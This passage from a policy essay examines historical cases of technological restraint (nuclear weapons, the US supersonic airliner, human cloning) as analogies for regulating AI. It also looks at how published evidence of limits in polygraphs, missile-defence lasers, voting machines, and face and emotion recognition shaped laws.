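In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried to use President Trump's tax and spending bill to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. The Senate's milder version would only have kept states that regulated AI from using a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure, according to Insurance Journal (2025). Inside Privacy reported that opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors.

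Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, negotiated a compromise with Senator Ted Cruz that would have shortened the ban to five years and, PBS reported, tried to spare certain state laws, such as those protecting children or country musicians from harmful AI tools. After the deal collapsed, Blackburn joined Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, in proposing to remove the whole provision, and the Senate agreed on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. "We can't just run over good state consumer protection laws," Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

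The margin makes the opposition look stronger than it was. Only Senator Thom Tillis voted to keep the provision, so Cruz, who had been trying to save a shorter version, must have voted to remove it. By then a vote to keep it would probably have achieved nothing.

Still, the vote is evidence against the view that talk of an unstoppable technology has made legislators give up on regulation. Senators had heard that talk for two years, and they protected the states' power to write AI laws anyway. But they were not voting on whether to slow AI down, and a senator could think AI was unstoppable while wanting Tennessee to be able to protect its singers.

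Local bans on new data centres, of the kind Sacks complained about in July 2026, come closer to slowing AI itself because they limit computing power. The officials who pass them may be thinking about electricity bills and have no opinion about whether AI is inevitable, and the company may build in the next county instead. But they are acting as if they have a choice about at least the part of AI that would be built near them.

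### "It is coming" as a reason for rules

Many people who say that AI is coming want more regulation because of it. In *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, published by his office the day after the July 2023 hearing, Senator Richard Blumenthal warned that "AI is here" and called for controlling it. The economists' statement "We Must Act Now" makes a similar argument. According to Axios (2025), Senator Chris Murphy argued that America needed to regulate AI in order to win the race with China, which companies usually cite as a reason not to regulate.

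These speakers accept that AI will arrive, perhaps soon, but reject the claim that rules cannot alter its course. They therefore treat a short deadline as a reason to regulate quickly. At the July 2023 hearing, Dario Amodei said that within two or three years AI might enable many more people to carry out biological attacks, and he wanted mandatory safety tests in place by about 2025 or 2026.

Amodei also told senators that there were bottlenecks in making AI, including chips and the machines that manufacture them, and asked Congress to secure that supply chain. Seven weeks later, Dally told the same subcommittee that there was no chokepoint. Both men represented companies with a great deal to gain from AI, and both expected it to keep spreading. They disagreed about whether a government could control anything that would slow it, and senators could have checked that by finding out who makes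 the chips.

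## Have societies stopped technologies that were thought unstoppable?

People called earlier technologies unstoppable too, and sometimes they were wrong. *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), an essay by the AI governance researcher Matthijs Maas, describes technologies that governments and companies delayed, abandoned or never built, although many people at the time thought they were inevitable.

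### Maas's list of about 160 cases

The essay draws on a longer list, which Maas put at about 160 "candidate cases". He looked for any kind of restraint, whether unilateral, agreed among several actors or imposed by outsiders. He rated each case on how strong the restraint was and how far it might apply to advanced AI, but admitted that the ratings were subjective and that many cases needed much more work. The list is incomplete, according to the notes to a podcast interview with him, *Can we pause AI Development?*. His descriptions of the list include no rule for what counts as a case.

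Without such a rule, the list mixes very different cases. People wove for five thousand years, but nobody introduced the flying shuttle until 1733, apparently because nobody had noticed the opportunity. That delay doesn't fit Maas's own definition of restraint, which requires a decision to hold back. In England, investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them.

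In other cases people did decide to stop, for many different reasons. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all gave up on "death dust", a radiological weapon. The physicist Edward Teller wanted a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but it never got past the design stage. A Soviet committee cancelled OGAS, an early version of the internet, and conflicts of interest among French officials helped to end the hovertrain. In the early 1990s the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ended a ten-year AI programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing.

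Maas thinks that restraint was more common than it looks, because people remember the weapons that countries built and the treaties that failed to prevent them, while weapons that nobody built get little mention, if they are recorded at all. He is probably right, but his list, like Ogburn and Thomas's list of simultaneous inventions, includes only one kind of outcome. It can show that restraint sometimes happens, but to estimate how often restraint works, he would also need the attempts that failed, such as the American controls on encryption.

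### Nuclear weapons after Kennedy's forecast

In 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, wrote that no country had yet "resisted the temptation to make its own atomic weapons" once it was able to. Only three countries had them at the time, so he was generalising from few cases. But most experts agreed with him. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* cites a survey of forecasts from 1949 to 1964, the great majority of which treated the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries as inevitable.

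In the most famous forecast, President John F. Kennedy said he was haunted by the feeling that, "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963). He was arguing for a treaty, much as MIRI warns about superintelligence to make the case for building an off switch.

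According to Asterisk, Kennedy relied on a secret study by his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, which named eight countries that might get the bomb by 1973: China, Sweden, India, Australia, Japan, South Africa, Germany and Israel. Only China and Israel had it by then. India exploded a device in 1974 and South Africa later built six warheads, but the other four never built any. The study was therefore fairly good at identifying countries that might want the bomb, but much too pessimistic about how many would get it.

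*When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?* (Bleek, 2017) counts 31 countries that at least explored starting a nuclear weapons programme. Seventeen launched one (another summary of the paper gives sixteen), and ten ended up with weapons they could deliver. About two-thirds of the countries that considered the bomb never got it, and most of these stopped before launching a programme. Of the countries that did launch one, about six in ten got the bomb. This fits Winner's view that people have the most choice at the beginning, though the countries that launched programmes may also have wanted the bomb more.

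Several things held the others back. The United States promised to defend allies that did without nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union suppressed its allies' nuclear ambitions. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty was weak at first, since France and China stayed out and inspectors saw only what countries chose to declare. India's test alarmed the countries that exported nuclear equipment, and they agreed on export controls. Sanctions followed, as did Israeli air strikes on reactors in Iraq and Syria. Asterisk suggests that a growing norm against acquiring the bomb may have mattered more than any of these. This is hard to test because the norm developed alongside the guarantees and threats.

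Forecasts of nuclear proliferation may have helped to prevent it. Experts had long expected countries with nuclear power stations to build bombs. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls this belief at least partly a "self-defeating prophecy", because worried governments acted on it. They watched civilian programmes closely, which made a secret weapons programme easier to detect, and a country with power stations also had more to lose from sanctions. In Merton's example of a bank run, by contrast, the prediction brings about the failure. Telling people that a technology will spread can evidently lead them either to accept it or to resist it, depending largely on whether they also hear that they can do something about it.

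The number of nuclear powers has stayed low. SIPRI (2026), the Stockholm peace research institute, counts nine, one fewer than Bleek's ten because South Africa dismantled its warheads. But nobody stopped the countries that were ahead from building large arsenals. The United States and the Soviet Union had about 57,000 nuclear weapons aimed at each other when the Cold War ended. That number has fallen a great deal since, but military stockpiles are growing again. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) puts them at about 9,745 warheads in January 2026, roughly 130 more than a year before.

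### The supersonic airliner

In September 1969 President Richard Nixon decided to keep paying for the development of an American supersonic airliner. He argued that somebody was going to build such aircraft, so the question was whether passengers would fly in American or foreign ones. His argument had some support, since the Soviet Tu-144 had first flown the previous December and the British and French Concorde in March.

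Congress stopped funding the American supersonic airliner in March 1971, with the Senate voting 51 to 46 against it. Opponents said that the aircraft would be too expensive, would make airports unbearable and might damage the upper atmosphere. They also objected to the sonic boom, the bang that people hear along the whole route of a supersonic flight. In 1964, the government had tested public reactions by flying supersonic jets over Oklahoma City several times a day for about six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could never learn to live with the noise. In 1973, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying supersonically over American land.

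Nixon was right that other countries would build supersonic airliners, but wrong about what America would lose by not building one. The Tu-144 carried passengers for less than a year. Only fourteen Concordes flew for airlines, and the last retired in 2003. When a politician warns that a rival will build a technology first, somebody should ask whether the rival will benefit from it.

The vote to cut funding stopped only Boeing, but the ban applied to everyone who wanted to fly over the United States at supersonic speed, including Concorde's operators. A country with a market that large can affect a technology it doesn't make.

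The ban also lasted 52 years before President Trump ordered the FAA, in June 2025, to repeal it and set noise limits instead, with the permanent standard due by June 2027. By then, engineers had worked on reducing the sonic booms that led to the ban. In January 2025, Boom Supersonic flew a small test aircraft faster than sound without an audible boom reaching the ground. If supersonic airliners return, they will probably be quieter than the one Congress refused to fund.

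### Human reproductive cloning

In February 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell. Many people expected a cloned human baby to be next. In 2001 the fertility specialist Panos Zavos announced that he and an Italian colleague would produce one, and he too said that the genie was out of the bottle. Clonaid, a company linked to a UFO religion, claimed in December 2002 that a cloned baby had been born, but it never offered proof.

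President Clinton barred federal funding for human cloning within weeks of the news about Dolly the sheep. Nineteen European countries signed a treaty against human cloning in January 1998, and Britain made it a crime in 2001. The United Nations adopted only a nonbinding declaration, and the US Congress debated a national ban without passing one. The danger of the procedure probably deterred doctors at least as much as the law did. Dolly was the only live birth from 277 attempts, and a doctor who tried to clone a person would have had to put many women through failed pregnancies.

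The restraint on human reproductive cloning has held, and nobody has produced evidence of a cloned child, even though the technical obstacles have shrunk. Researchers in Oregon obtained stem cells from cloned human embryos in 2013, and scientists in Shanghai produced two cloned monkeys in 2018.

Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025), who think restraint is futile, compare humanity in *The future of AI is already written* to a stream that will reach the valley floor whatever barriers people put in its way. (This is Matthew Barnett, not Peter Barnett, who wrote *The Closing Window*.) They concede that cloning looks like "a genuine counterexample", but point out that it would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage and that only about one generation has passed since it became feasible. Both points are fair. A country that banned cloning in 1998, for example, did not have to worry about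 falling behind by 2005.

The three run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all jobs, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for work. The Cosmos Institute calls such views "technocalvinism" and objects that they excuse people from blame for speeding up harmful technologies. Their argument is an example of the justificatory determinism that Wyatt described. But a self-interested argument can still be correct, and another part of theirs is more interesting.

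Barnett and colleagues argue that a society can easily give up a technology when something else does nearly the same job. A country without nuclear power can burn gas, for example. They say the real test is a technology with no substitute, such as nuclear weapons, which many countries built and kept. But most of the countries that considered nuclear weapons went without them. Barnett and colleagues could reply that Germany and Japan did have a substitute in American protection. If so, governments can sometimes create the substitute that makes restraint possible. Some AI proposals take this approach, including "Chips for Peace", which Hatz (2025) describes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*. Under this proposal, countries that regulated their most advanced AI would share its benefits, while countries that stayed out would have trouble getting chips.

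### Whether the abandoned technologies would have worked

Many of Maas's cases may show only that people drop technologies that don't work or aren't profitable. He wrote that electric cars sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, then declined because buyers saw petrol cars as more masculine and wanted to go touring. Gietelink Oldenziel, commenting on Maas's essay, thought it far more likely that the batteries were not good enough. He pointed out that the energy density of batteries had risen about fivefold between 1990 and 2020 alone, and asked whether anyone could show that ideas about masculinity had an effect of similar size.

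Dafoe has the stronger argument here. A kilogram of petrol holds about 12,000 watt-hours, roughly forty times as much as a good modern battery, so a car can travel a long way even if its engine wastes most of that energy. Rob Wiblin suggested to Dafoe that batteries might have improved sooner if electric cars had kept selling, but even if they had improved five or ten years sooner, drivers would still have waited most of the century for them.

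Maas had anticipated the general objection. He argued that when a government gives up a technology over its risks, cost or morality, people later assume that it could never have worked and that the government would otherwise have raced for it. He accepted that officials often stopped because they thought a project was hopeless or too expensive. Other projects ended because of political infighting or diplomacy, and a few because of treaties, public pressure or real worry about the risks.

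His reply shows that we cannot infer whether a technology would have worked just from the fact that people abandoned it. The only way to settle a particular case is to find out what the decision-makers believed and what happened to anyone who went ahead.

By that standard, nuclear weapons are the best evidence for restraint, because they were known to work and some countries that could have built them chose not to. Cloning is weaker evidence because it was dangerous and few people wanted it.

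The supersonic airliner is harder to classify. Concorde's poor sales suggest that Congress gave up a bad investment, but Concorde sold badly partly because a ban on supersonic flight over land kept it from flying at full speed between New York and Los Angeles. The ban doesn't fully explain the poor sales, since Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde in January 1973, before the ban took effect, although they knew it was probably coming because the FAA had already proposed it. A historian who looked only at Concorde's accounts would miss the ban's effect and make the mistake that Maas describes.

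The research group AI Impacts has tried to avoid the problem by counting cases more strictly. Its *Incentivized technologies not pursued* collects cases in which someone apparently had a large incentive to proceed. A narrower category, "resisted technological temptations", covers people who held back for ethical reasons or to avoid harming others, rather than to avoid harm they would soon suffer themselves. One entry is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, which the group values at between $1 trillion and $10 trillion a year by mid-century. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* adds studies of nuclear power and of human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. The list is much shorter than Maas's, but each case on it is a better answer to the objection.

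### What AI has in common with these cases

Maas did not think his cases showed that restraint would be easy for AI. He named three features that seemed to have helped when one country or company held back, and judged them absent or weaker for AI. He wrote this in August 2022, three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | US supersonic airliner | Human cloning | Advanced AI in 2026 |
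|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long development with nothing to sell on the way | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
| One institution in charge | Yes, in each country | Yes | No | No for models; a few firms make the chips |
| Public aversion | Strong | Strong | Very strong | Much stronger than in 2022 |

AI differs most from the earlier cases on the first feature. Boeing had nothing to sell until its airliner was finished, so cancelling it took nothing away from passengers. AI companies sell each model while they train the next, and every useful product gives investors a reason to fund another. A government that wanted to stop them would have to interrupt a business that already has customers.

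The Senate could end the American supersonic airliner with one vote because the government was paying for most of it. No legislature pays for the training of frontier models in the same way, and companies in at least two countries build them. Nearly all of these companies need the same kind of chips, though, and Peter Barnett wants governments to control that bottleneck. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing only for himself, also thinks the bottleneck gives governments considerable leverage. But Asterisk points out that an inspector who finds a large group of computers may struggle to tell what they are doing.

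Public aversion has changed most since Maas wrote. Most Americans in the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey wanted an immediate pause in AI development, and some local governments have since banned new data centres. But many people who want AI to slow down also use it, so their opposition may weaken when a rule threatens something they like. People who disliked the sonic boom had never depended on supersonic flights. The history of human cloning suggests that public aversion can stop a technology even without a single owner or a worldwide law, but nobody was making much money from cloning people.

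A more basic problem with the nuclear comparison is that successful restraint was mostly by countries that did not yet have the bomb, while a limit on training frontier models would have to bind the leaders. The United States did offer to hand nuclear technology over to an international body in 1946, under the Baruch Plan. According to one of the 43 works Hatz reviewed on the lessons of nuclear history for AI, the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it looked like a way to make American dominance permanent. China might see an American proposal to freeze AI at its current level in the same way.

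AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) argues that the comparison raises expectations too high and distracts from practical rules for particular industries. Hatz accepts that the technologies are very different, since AI has uses throughout the economy and is harder to detect, but still sees value in learning which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

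Leaders might have one reason to hold back on AI that they lacked with the bomb, if they came to believe that building it could kill their own citizens. In the 1940s neither superpower thought that merely building a bomb might destroy it. Carlsmith imagines a country that faces a 50% risk of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, a 60% risk if its rival does, and a 10% risk if neither rushes. If the rival is rushing, the country has a reason to rush too. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction, and winning may not be worth that. Carlsmith admits that the argument fails if one side thinks the danger is imaginary, and he is much less hopeful about restraint between countries than within one.

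*Muddling along is more likely than dystopia* argues that governments can prevent a new technology from being invented much more easily than they can stop others from copying it, because a copier already knows that it works. Maas's later essay *Technically Lost* supports this. He looked for technologies that had been permanently lost and found almost none, but he did find that the practical skill of making something can disappear surprisingly fast. In the late 1980s the United States forgot how to make FOGBANK, a secret material in its nuclear warheads, and had to work it out again in the early 2000s. This is less likely to happen with AI, because a company that stopped training for ten years might have to rehire its engineers but could run its old models immediately.

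## When proof of a technology's limits changed the law

Governments have sometimes restricted a technology after somebody published evidence that it did not work as promised, as with lie detectors, electronic voting machines, face recognition, and software for reading emotions from faces. Congress also held back a plan to shoot down missiles from space, around the time physicists reported how far lasers fell short of what the plan needed.

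In all five cases a capability limit was documented before a decision, but that order alone is weak evidence that the finding influenced the decision. The evidence is good where officials wrote the finding into a law or gave it as their reason. Where only the dates connect the two, officials might have made the same decision without the finding. The cases also cannot show how often evidence of limits changes the law, because only cases in which a decision followed were selected.

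### Lie detectors

A polygraph records a person's blood pressure, breathing and sweating while an examiner asks questions. The examiner judges from signs of stress whether the person lied. Police used the machine first, but by the late 1980s Americans were taking more than two million tests a year, mostly because private employers wanted to screen out dishonest workers. That figure comes from the Senate Committee on Labor and Human Resources' *Polygraph Protection Act of 1987* (1988), a report on a bill to restrict the tests.

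The main review of the evidence began with a different worry, government secrets. In February 1983 the leading Democrat and Republican on the House Government Operations Committee asked the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, how well polygraphs worked. A month later President Ronald Reagan authorised federal agencies to require employees to take the test in leak investigations. In October his administration approved it for screening people with access to highly classified information. OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) came out in November, while Congress was still considering these plans.

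OTA found 24 studies that met minimum scientific standards and used the most common method in criminal investigations. In this method, the examiner compares a suspect's reactions to questions about the crime with his reactions to vaguer questions about past misdeeds. The review's last chapter, *Conclusions*, gives the results.

| Result | Ten studies of real cases | Fourteen simulations |
|---|---|---|
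| Guilty people correctly identified | 71–99%, average 86% | 35–100%, average 64% |
| Innocent people correctly cleared | 13–94%, average 76% | 32–91%, average 58% |
| Innocent people judged deceptive | 0–75%, average 19% | 2–51%, average 14% |
| Guilty people judged truthful | 0–29%, average 10% | 0–29%, average 10% |

The remaining tests were inconclusive, and OTA counted those as errors. It concluded that the polygraph detected lies better than chance in criminal investigations, but that the results varied too much for any single accuracy figure. Only four studies were relevant to screening, and none assessed the polygraph's accuracy for the kind of screening the administration wanted.

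Another problem with screening is that most of the people tested are innocent. Suppose one of 1,000 employees tested is leaking secrets and the polygraph is right 99% of the time. It would probably catch the leaker, but it would also implicate about ten innocent people. Police usually narrow a case to a few suspects before using a polygraph, so they expose fewer innocent people to its errors.

Congress drew on OTA's review when it passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act in 1988. The Senate committee and a Senate sponsor of the ban both quoted OTA's conclusion that there was very little evidence for polygraph screening. Following OTA's distinction, the committee's bill banned the tests that had little evidence behind them and allowed, under strict conditions, the one kind that had some. An employer investigating a theft could still ask an employee to take a test if it had reasonable grounds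 to suspect him, but could not punish him for the result without other evidence.

The Act eliminated 85% of the polygraph tests then given, according to Cross's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1989). This matches the committee's figures, which show that job applicants took 70% of the tests and employees chosen at random took 15%.

OTA's review cannot fully explain why a law passed. The House Government Operations Committee had concluded in 1965 and again in 1976 that too little evidence supported the polygraph, and private employers kept using it. Members of Congress introduced almost 50 bills on the subject from 1973 on. By the time one passed, employers were testing many more people, and labour and civil liberties groups wanted a law.

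State laws had also been easy to evade. The committee heard about a man who applied for a sales job in Maryland, where employers could not require the test. When he declined it, the company said it would assign him to a store in Virginia, where he would have to take it.

Associations of bankers, grocers and restaurants opposed a stricter House bill but supported the Senate's version, presumably because it still let employers use the polygraph after a theft. The committee found no evidence that companies lost more to dishonest employees in states that had already banned the tests.

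The exemptions follow the evidence much less closely. The U.S. Congress' *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* does not apply to federal, state or local governments, so it did not restrict the government testing that had prompted OTA's review. The committee argued that the Constitution already protected public employees and that most of the abuse was in private companies. A CIA staff memo, *Senate Passage of Polygraph Legislation* (1988), shows that the agency had its own exemptions and expected Congress to deal with any remaining concerns before the final vote.

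The Act also lets security firms test applicants for certain guard jobs, and drug companies test applicants who would handle controlled substances. The Senate committee's version had exempted neither industry. These are screening tests, the kind with the least evidence behind them. Congress apparently accepted a doubtful test for jobs where a dishonest employee could do the most damage. The risk of damage is a poor reason to rely on a doubtful test, because those are also the jobs where wrongly passing a dishonest applicant is most dangerous.

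The Act and its exemptions were still in the U.S. Code in 2024. They may have lasted partly because Congress did not tie the ban to the polygraph's error rate. The ban covers any similar mechanical or electrical device used to judge honesty, and the committee wanted it to include future devices, so the maker of a much better lie detector would have to persuade Congress to change the law.

Government polygraph screening took longer to change. The National Academy of Sciences questioned its accuracy in 2002, and in October 2006 the Department of Energy began requiring a specific cause to screen applicants and staff. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy* (2007), the department described its new rules as more in line with the academy's recommendations. Some members of Congress had also been pressing for the change.

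### Lasers against missiles

In March 1983 Reagan called on American scientists to develop a system that could destroy nuclear missiles before they reached the United States. Many people expected directed-energy weapons, which fire lasers or particle beams, to be crucial to this plan, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI). That November the American Physical Society authorised a study of these weapons. Physics Today records that the Pentagon's head of research endorsed the idea of an independent review. The society hoped to have a report by autumn 1985 but did not publish one until April 1987.

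The American Physical Society's *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* compared existing lasers with what a missile defence would need. The most developed chemical lasers had produced more than 200 kilowatts and needed to be at least a hundred times as powerful. Excimer lasers had produced pulses of about 10 kilojoules, but a ground-based weapon would need at least 100 megajoules, or ten thousand times as much. Aiming, tracking and power supplies would also need large improvements, and the whole system would have to survive an attack.

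The physicists found that nobody had enough information to decide whether such weapons were possible, and that getting it would take at least a decade of intensive research even if everything went well. This was strong evidence against early deployment but much weaker evidence that the weapons could never be built. They added that an attacker could use the same years to develop decoys and other countermeasures, which might need much smaller technical improvements than the lasers did.

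SDI's supporters disputed the study. The Heritage Foundation's *Why the Physicists' SDI Study Is Flawed* (1987) argued that the study cast doubt on the whole programme while examining only directed energy, and that it did not justify its estimate of how long the research would take. The objection about scope was partly fair, because SDI also included interceptors that would destroy missiles by colliding with them, which the physicists had not explicitly reviewed. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos National Laboratory challenged the study on ten technical issues, and its chairmen answered him point by point in Canavan, Bloembergen and Patel's *Debate on APS Directed-Energy Weapons Study*. Peter Gwynne, reporting on the study's release in *Physicists Question SDI Weapons*, thought people would almost inevitably interpret such a report politically.

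Congress had been giving SDI less money than Reagan wanted for years before the study came out, and it continued to do so afterward. Before the study, it provided roughly $3.2 billion of the $4.8 billion the Pentagon requested for 1987, a cut of about a third. After the study, it provided roughly $3.6 billion of the $5.2 billion requested for 1988, a cut of slightly less than a third. There is no sign in these totals that the study changed any votes.

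Congress also restricted SDI testing in 1987, but mainly because of a dispute over the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Senator Sam Nunn had attacked the administration's loose reading of the treaty in March, a month before the physicists reported. The study probably gave sceptics better arguments, but its only link to these decisions is that they came after it.

The restraint did not last either. SDI's managers gave priority to interceptors, a different design to which the finding about lasers had little relevance. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, and in January 2025 President Trump ordered the development of space-based interceptors.

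### Electronic voting machines

After the disputed presidential election of 2000, Congress passed the Help America Vote Act, which led many counties to buy electronic voting machines. The machines were meant to end the problem of badly punched paper ballots, which had caused trouble in Florida, and they had passed federal testing. According to *Risks of E-voting* (Bishop and Wagner, 2007), manufacturers often refused independent reviews, saying the code was confidential.

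Debra Bowen became California's secretary of state, the official in charge of its elections, in January 2007. At her inauguration she announced a review of the state's voting systems, as she recalled in the California Secretary of State's *Conditional Approval of Election Systems and Software InkaVote Plus Precinct Ballot Counter*. Matt Bishop and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, led the review. Bowen gave their teams the equipment and source code for systems made by Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia.

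The teams found serious flaws in all three. One manufacturer had used its own name as a password. Malicious code could spread from one voting machine to a county's central computers during one election, then to every machine in the county at the next. On some systems, a voter could introduce the code in less than a minute while voting.

*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) explains that the testers deliberately ignored any seals, guards or other procedures that counties might use to protect the machines. The results therefore showed that the machines were not secure without those protections. They did not show that anyone had tampered with a real election, or how hard tampering would be in a careful county.

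On August 3, 2007, Bowen withdrew approval of all three companies' systems and immediately reapproved them with new conditions, according to Government Technology's *California Decertifies Voting Machines, Conditions Applied for Use*. Counties could use Diebold's and Sequoia's electronic voting machines only for early voting and, on election day, for voters with disabilities, with no more than one machine in each polling place. Officials also had to hand-count every vote cast on them. Hart's electronic machine and all three companies' paper-ballot scanners could stay in general use with better security and more audits.

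Of the decisions here, Bowen's has the clearest link to a finding. California law already required the secretary of state to review voting systems and withdraw approval from any that proved defective or unacceptable, and Bowen gave the scientists' findings as a reason for her decision. The law also explains her timing, since a withdrawal could affect only elections at least six months away. She made her decision two days before the deadline for the presidential primary on February 5, 2008.

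However, Bowen had planned the review before the teams found anything, and she openly preferred systems that voters could understand and officials could audit. A lawsuit was also challenging one of Diebold's machines under state law, as reported in Scoop's *Group Declares Victory In Electronic Voting Case*. Most voters would hardly notice the change, because at least two-thirds of Californians who voted in November 2006 had used paper ballots. If nearly all the state's voters had used electronic machines, Bowen would have found it much harder to restrict those machines six months before a primary.

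The restrictions lasted for most of the machines' working lives. The California Secretary of State's *Top-to-Bottom Review* lists revisions to the conditions as late as October 2009. In 2019 Bowen's successor, Alex Padilla, moved to withdraw approval from every system that had not passed the state's latest tests (*Secretary of State Alex Padilla Sets Deadline for Counties to Retire Old*). By then many machines were wearing out and some makers had stopped supplying parts. The state had budgeted $134 million for upgrades and replacements (Lapsley, *Notice of Withdrawal of Certification and Conditional Approval of Voting Systems*).

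### Face recognition

Companies sold face recognition to police as a quick and accurate way to identify people. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how accurately software from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ classified faces as male or female, using photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from six African and European countries. No program misclassified more than 0.8% of the lighter-skinned men, but one misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women.

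Police want to match faces to names, which is a different task from guessing someone's sex. In December 2019, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested 189 matching algorithms on more than 18 million photographs. When comparing two photographs, many of the algorithms mistook different people for the same person 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white faces. The gap was much smaller for some of the most accurate algorithms.

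San Francisco had already banned its police and other city agencies from using face recognition in May 2019, so NIST's results cannot have caused the ban. *Gender Shades* may have contributed, but the city also objected to constant government monitoring, which would be a problem even if the software made no mistakes. Boston passed its own ban in June 2020. Its police commissioner, William Gross, told the city council that he was not interested in the technology until it was 100% accurate. In Boston, at least, both the police and the council were discussing errors when the council voted.

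That same month, IBM stopped selling general-purpose face recognition, Amazon suspended police use of its software for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law governed it. All three announcements came within four days, about two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. The protests over his murder explain the timing much better than *Gender Shades* does, since the paper was already more than two years old. The research may explain why the companies chose to restrict face recognition in particular.

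Amazon later extended its suspension indefinitely, but several governments relaxed their rules. In 2021, Virginia required local police to get the legislature's approval to use face recognition, then in 2022 allowed them to use it for certain purposes. New Orleans banned it in 2020 and partly lifted the ban in 2022. California's three-year ban on face recognition in police body cameras, which legislators had justified partly by citing misidentifications, expired at the start of 2023.

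The software had improved greatly. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the *Gender Shades* test in August 2018 and found that Microsoft's error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen from 20.8% to 1.5%. Murders had also risen sharply in New Orleans, and officials there argued that the police needed every tool they could get.

Virginia's law shows the link between better software and looser rules most clearly. It allows police to use only algorithms that have correctly identified people at least 98% of the time in a relevant NIST test, with little variation between demographic groups. Legislators had turned the earlier objection into a standard that some products already met.

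### Emotion recognition

Some companies sell software meant to detect emotions from people's faces, for example to assess job applicants or check whether pupils are paying attention. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on whether a face reveals what a person feels. They found that people scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but most angry people do not scowl, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration.

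This problem is more basic than the errors *Gender Shades* reported. A program could recognise every scowl perfectly and still be wrong about who is angry. Training it on more photographs of scowling people would not help much, because the missing information is not in the face.

The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in April 2021, allowed emotion recognition but mainly required that people be told about it, with stricter duties for some uses by police and border officials. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to ban it in workplaces, schools, policing and border control. The final law, adopted in 2024, kept the ban only for workplaces and education, and made an exception for medical and safety purposes.

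Recital 44 of the EU AI Act, which helps explain the Act's rules, cites serious concerns about the scientific basis of emotion recognition systems. It lists limited reliability, a lack of specificity and limited generalisability among their main shortcomings. Barrett and her colleagues had judged the research by the same three standards. The recital names no study, so the overlap does not prove that its drafters used the paper, but they had clearly absorbed its argument.

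The doubts about the science do not explain the ban's limits. A scowl is no better evidence of anger in a police station than in an office, yet police may still use the software under the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The recital also cites the imbalance of power at work and in education, where people may find it hard to refuse. That explains why legislators protected employees and pupils. But suspects and asylum seekers have even less power, and legislators left them out because governments wanted to keep those uses legal, as the US government had wanted to keep the polygraph.

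The ban has applied only since February 2025, which is too short a time to show whether it will last.

### What the findings had in common

| Technology | Who documented the limit | Decision already pending | Link from finding to decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lie detectors | Congress's scientific advisers | Federal polygraph plans, later a bill on private employers | Senate report quotes the finding |
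| Missile defence lasers | A professional society | Annual defence budget | Sequence in time |
| Voting machines | University teams hired by the state | Approval for the 2008 elections | Official gave it as her reason |
| Face recognition | Academic researchers and a federal institute | City and state bills | Some officials cited errors; for the companies, mostly a sequence in time |
| Emotion recognition | Academic psychologists | EU AI Act | Recital makes the same criticisms without naming a study |

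All of these findings came from people who did not sell the technology, and most of those people had some official standing. This made the findings harder to dismiss as a rival's complaint. Official standing could also help assessors get access. Bishop and Wagner could examine source code only because a state official had it and gave it to them. OTA had less success with the CIA, which claimed to have classified research supporting its polygraph tests. OTA did not review that research.

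Officials also had a decision to make. Congress had ignored two earlier findings against the polygraph, and the later one that influenced it arrived when lawmakers were already debating whether to expand polygraph use. A pending decision gives officials a reason to read a technical report and opponents a reason to quote it, but the report may still not determine the outcome, as SDI's budget shows.

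Officials could act faster where they already had the legal power. Bowen needed about a week after the scientists' main reports came out, because California law already specified what to do with a defective voting system. Congress needed more than four years to turn OTA's review into a law. In both cases the restriction caused fairly little disruption, since Californians could vote on paper and employers could check references.

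The findings had much less effect on security agencies. Congress exempted intelligence work from its polygraph law, and the EU allowed police to use emotion recognition. Those agencies could argue that missing one spy or terrorist would be worse than accusing several innocent people. Employers with missing stock could make only a weaker version of that argument, and Congress banned most of the tests they wanted to use.

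### Why rules based on a limit weaken

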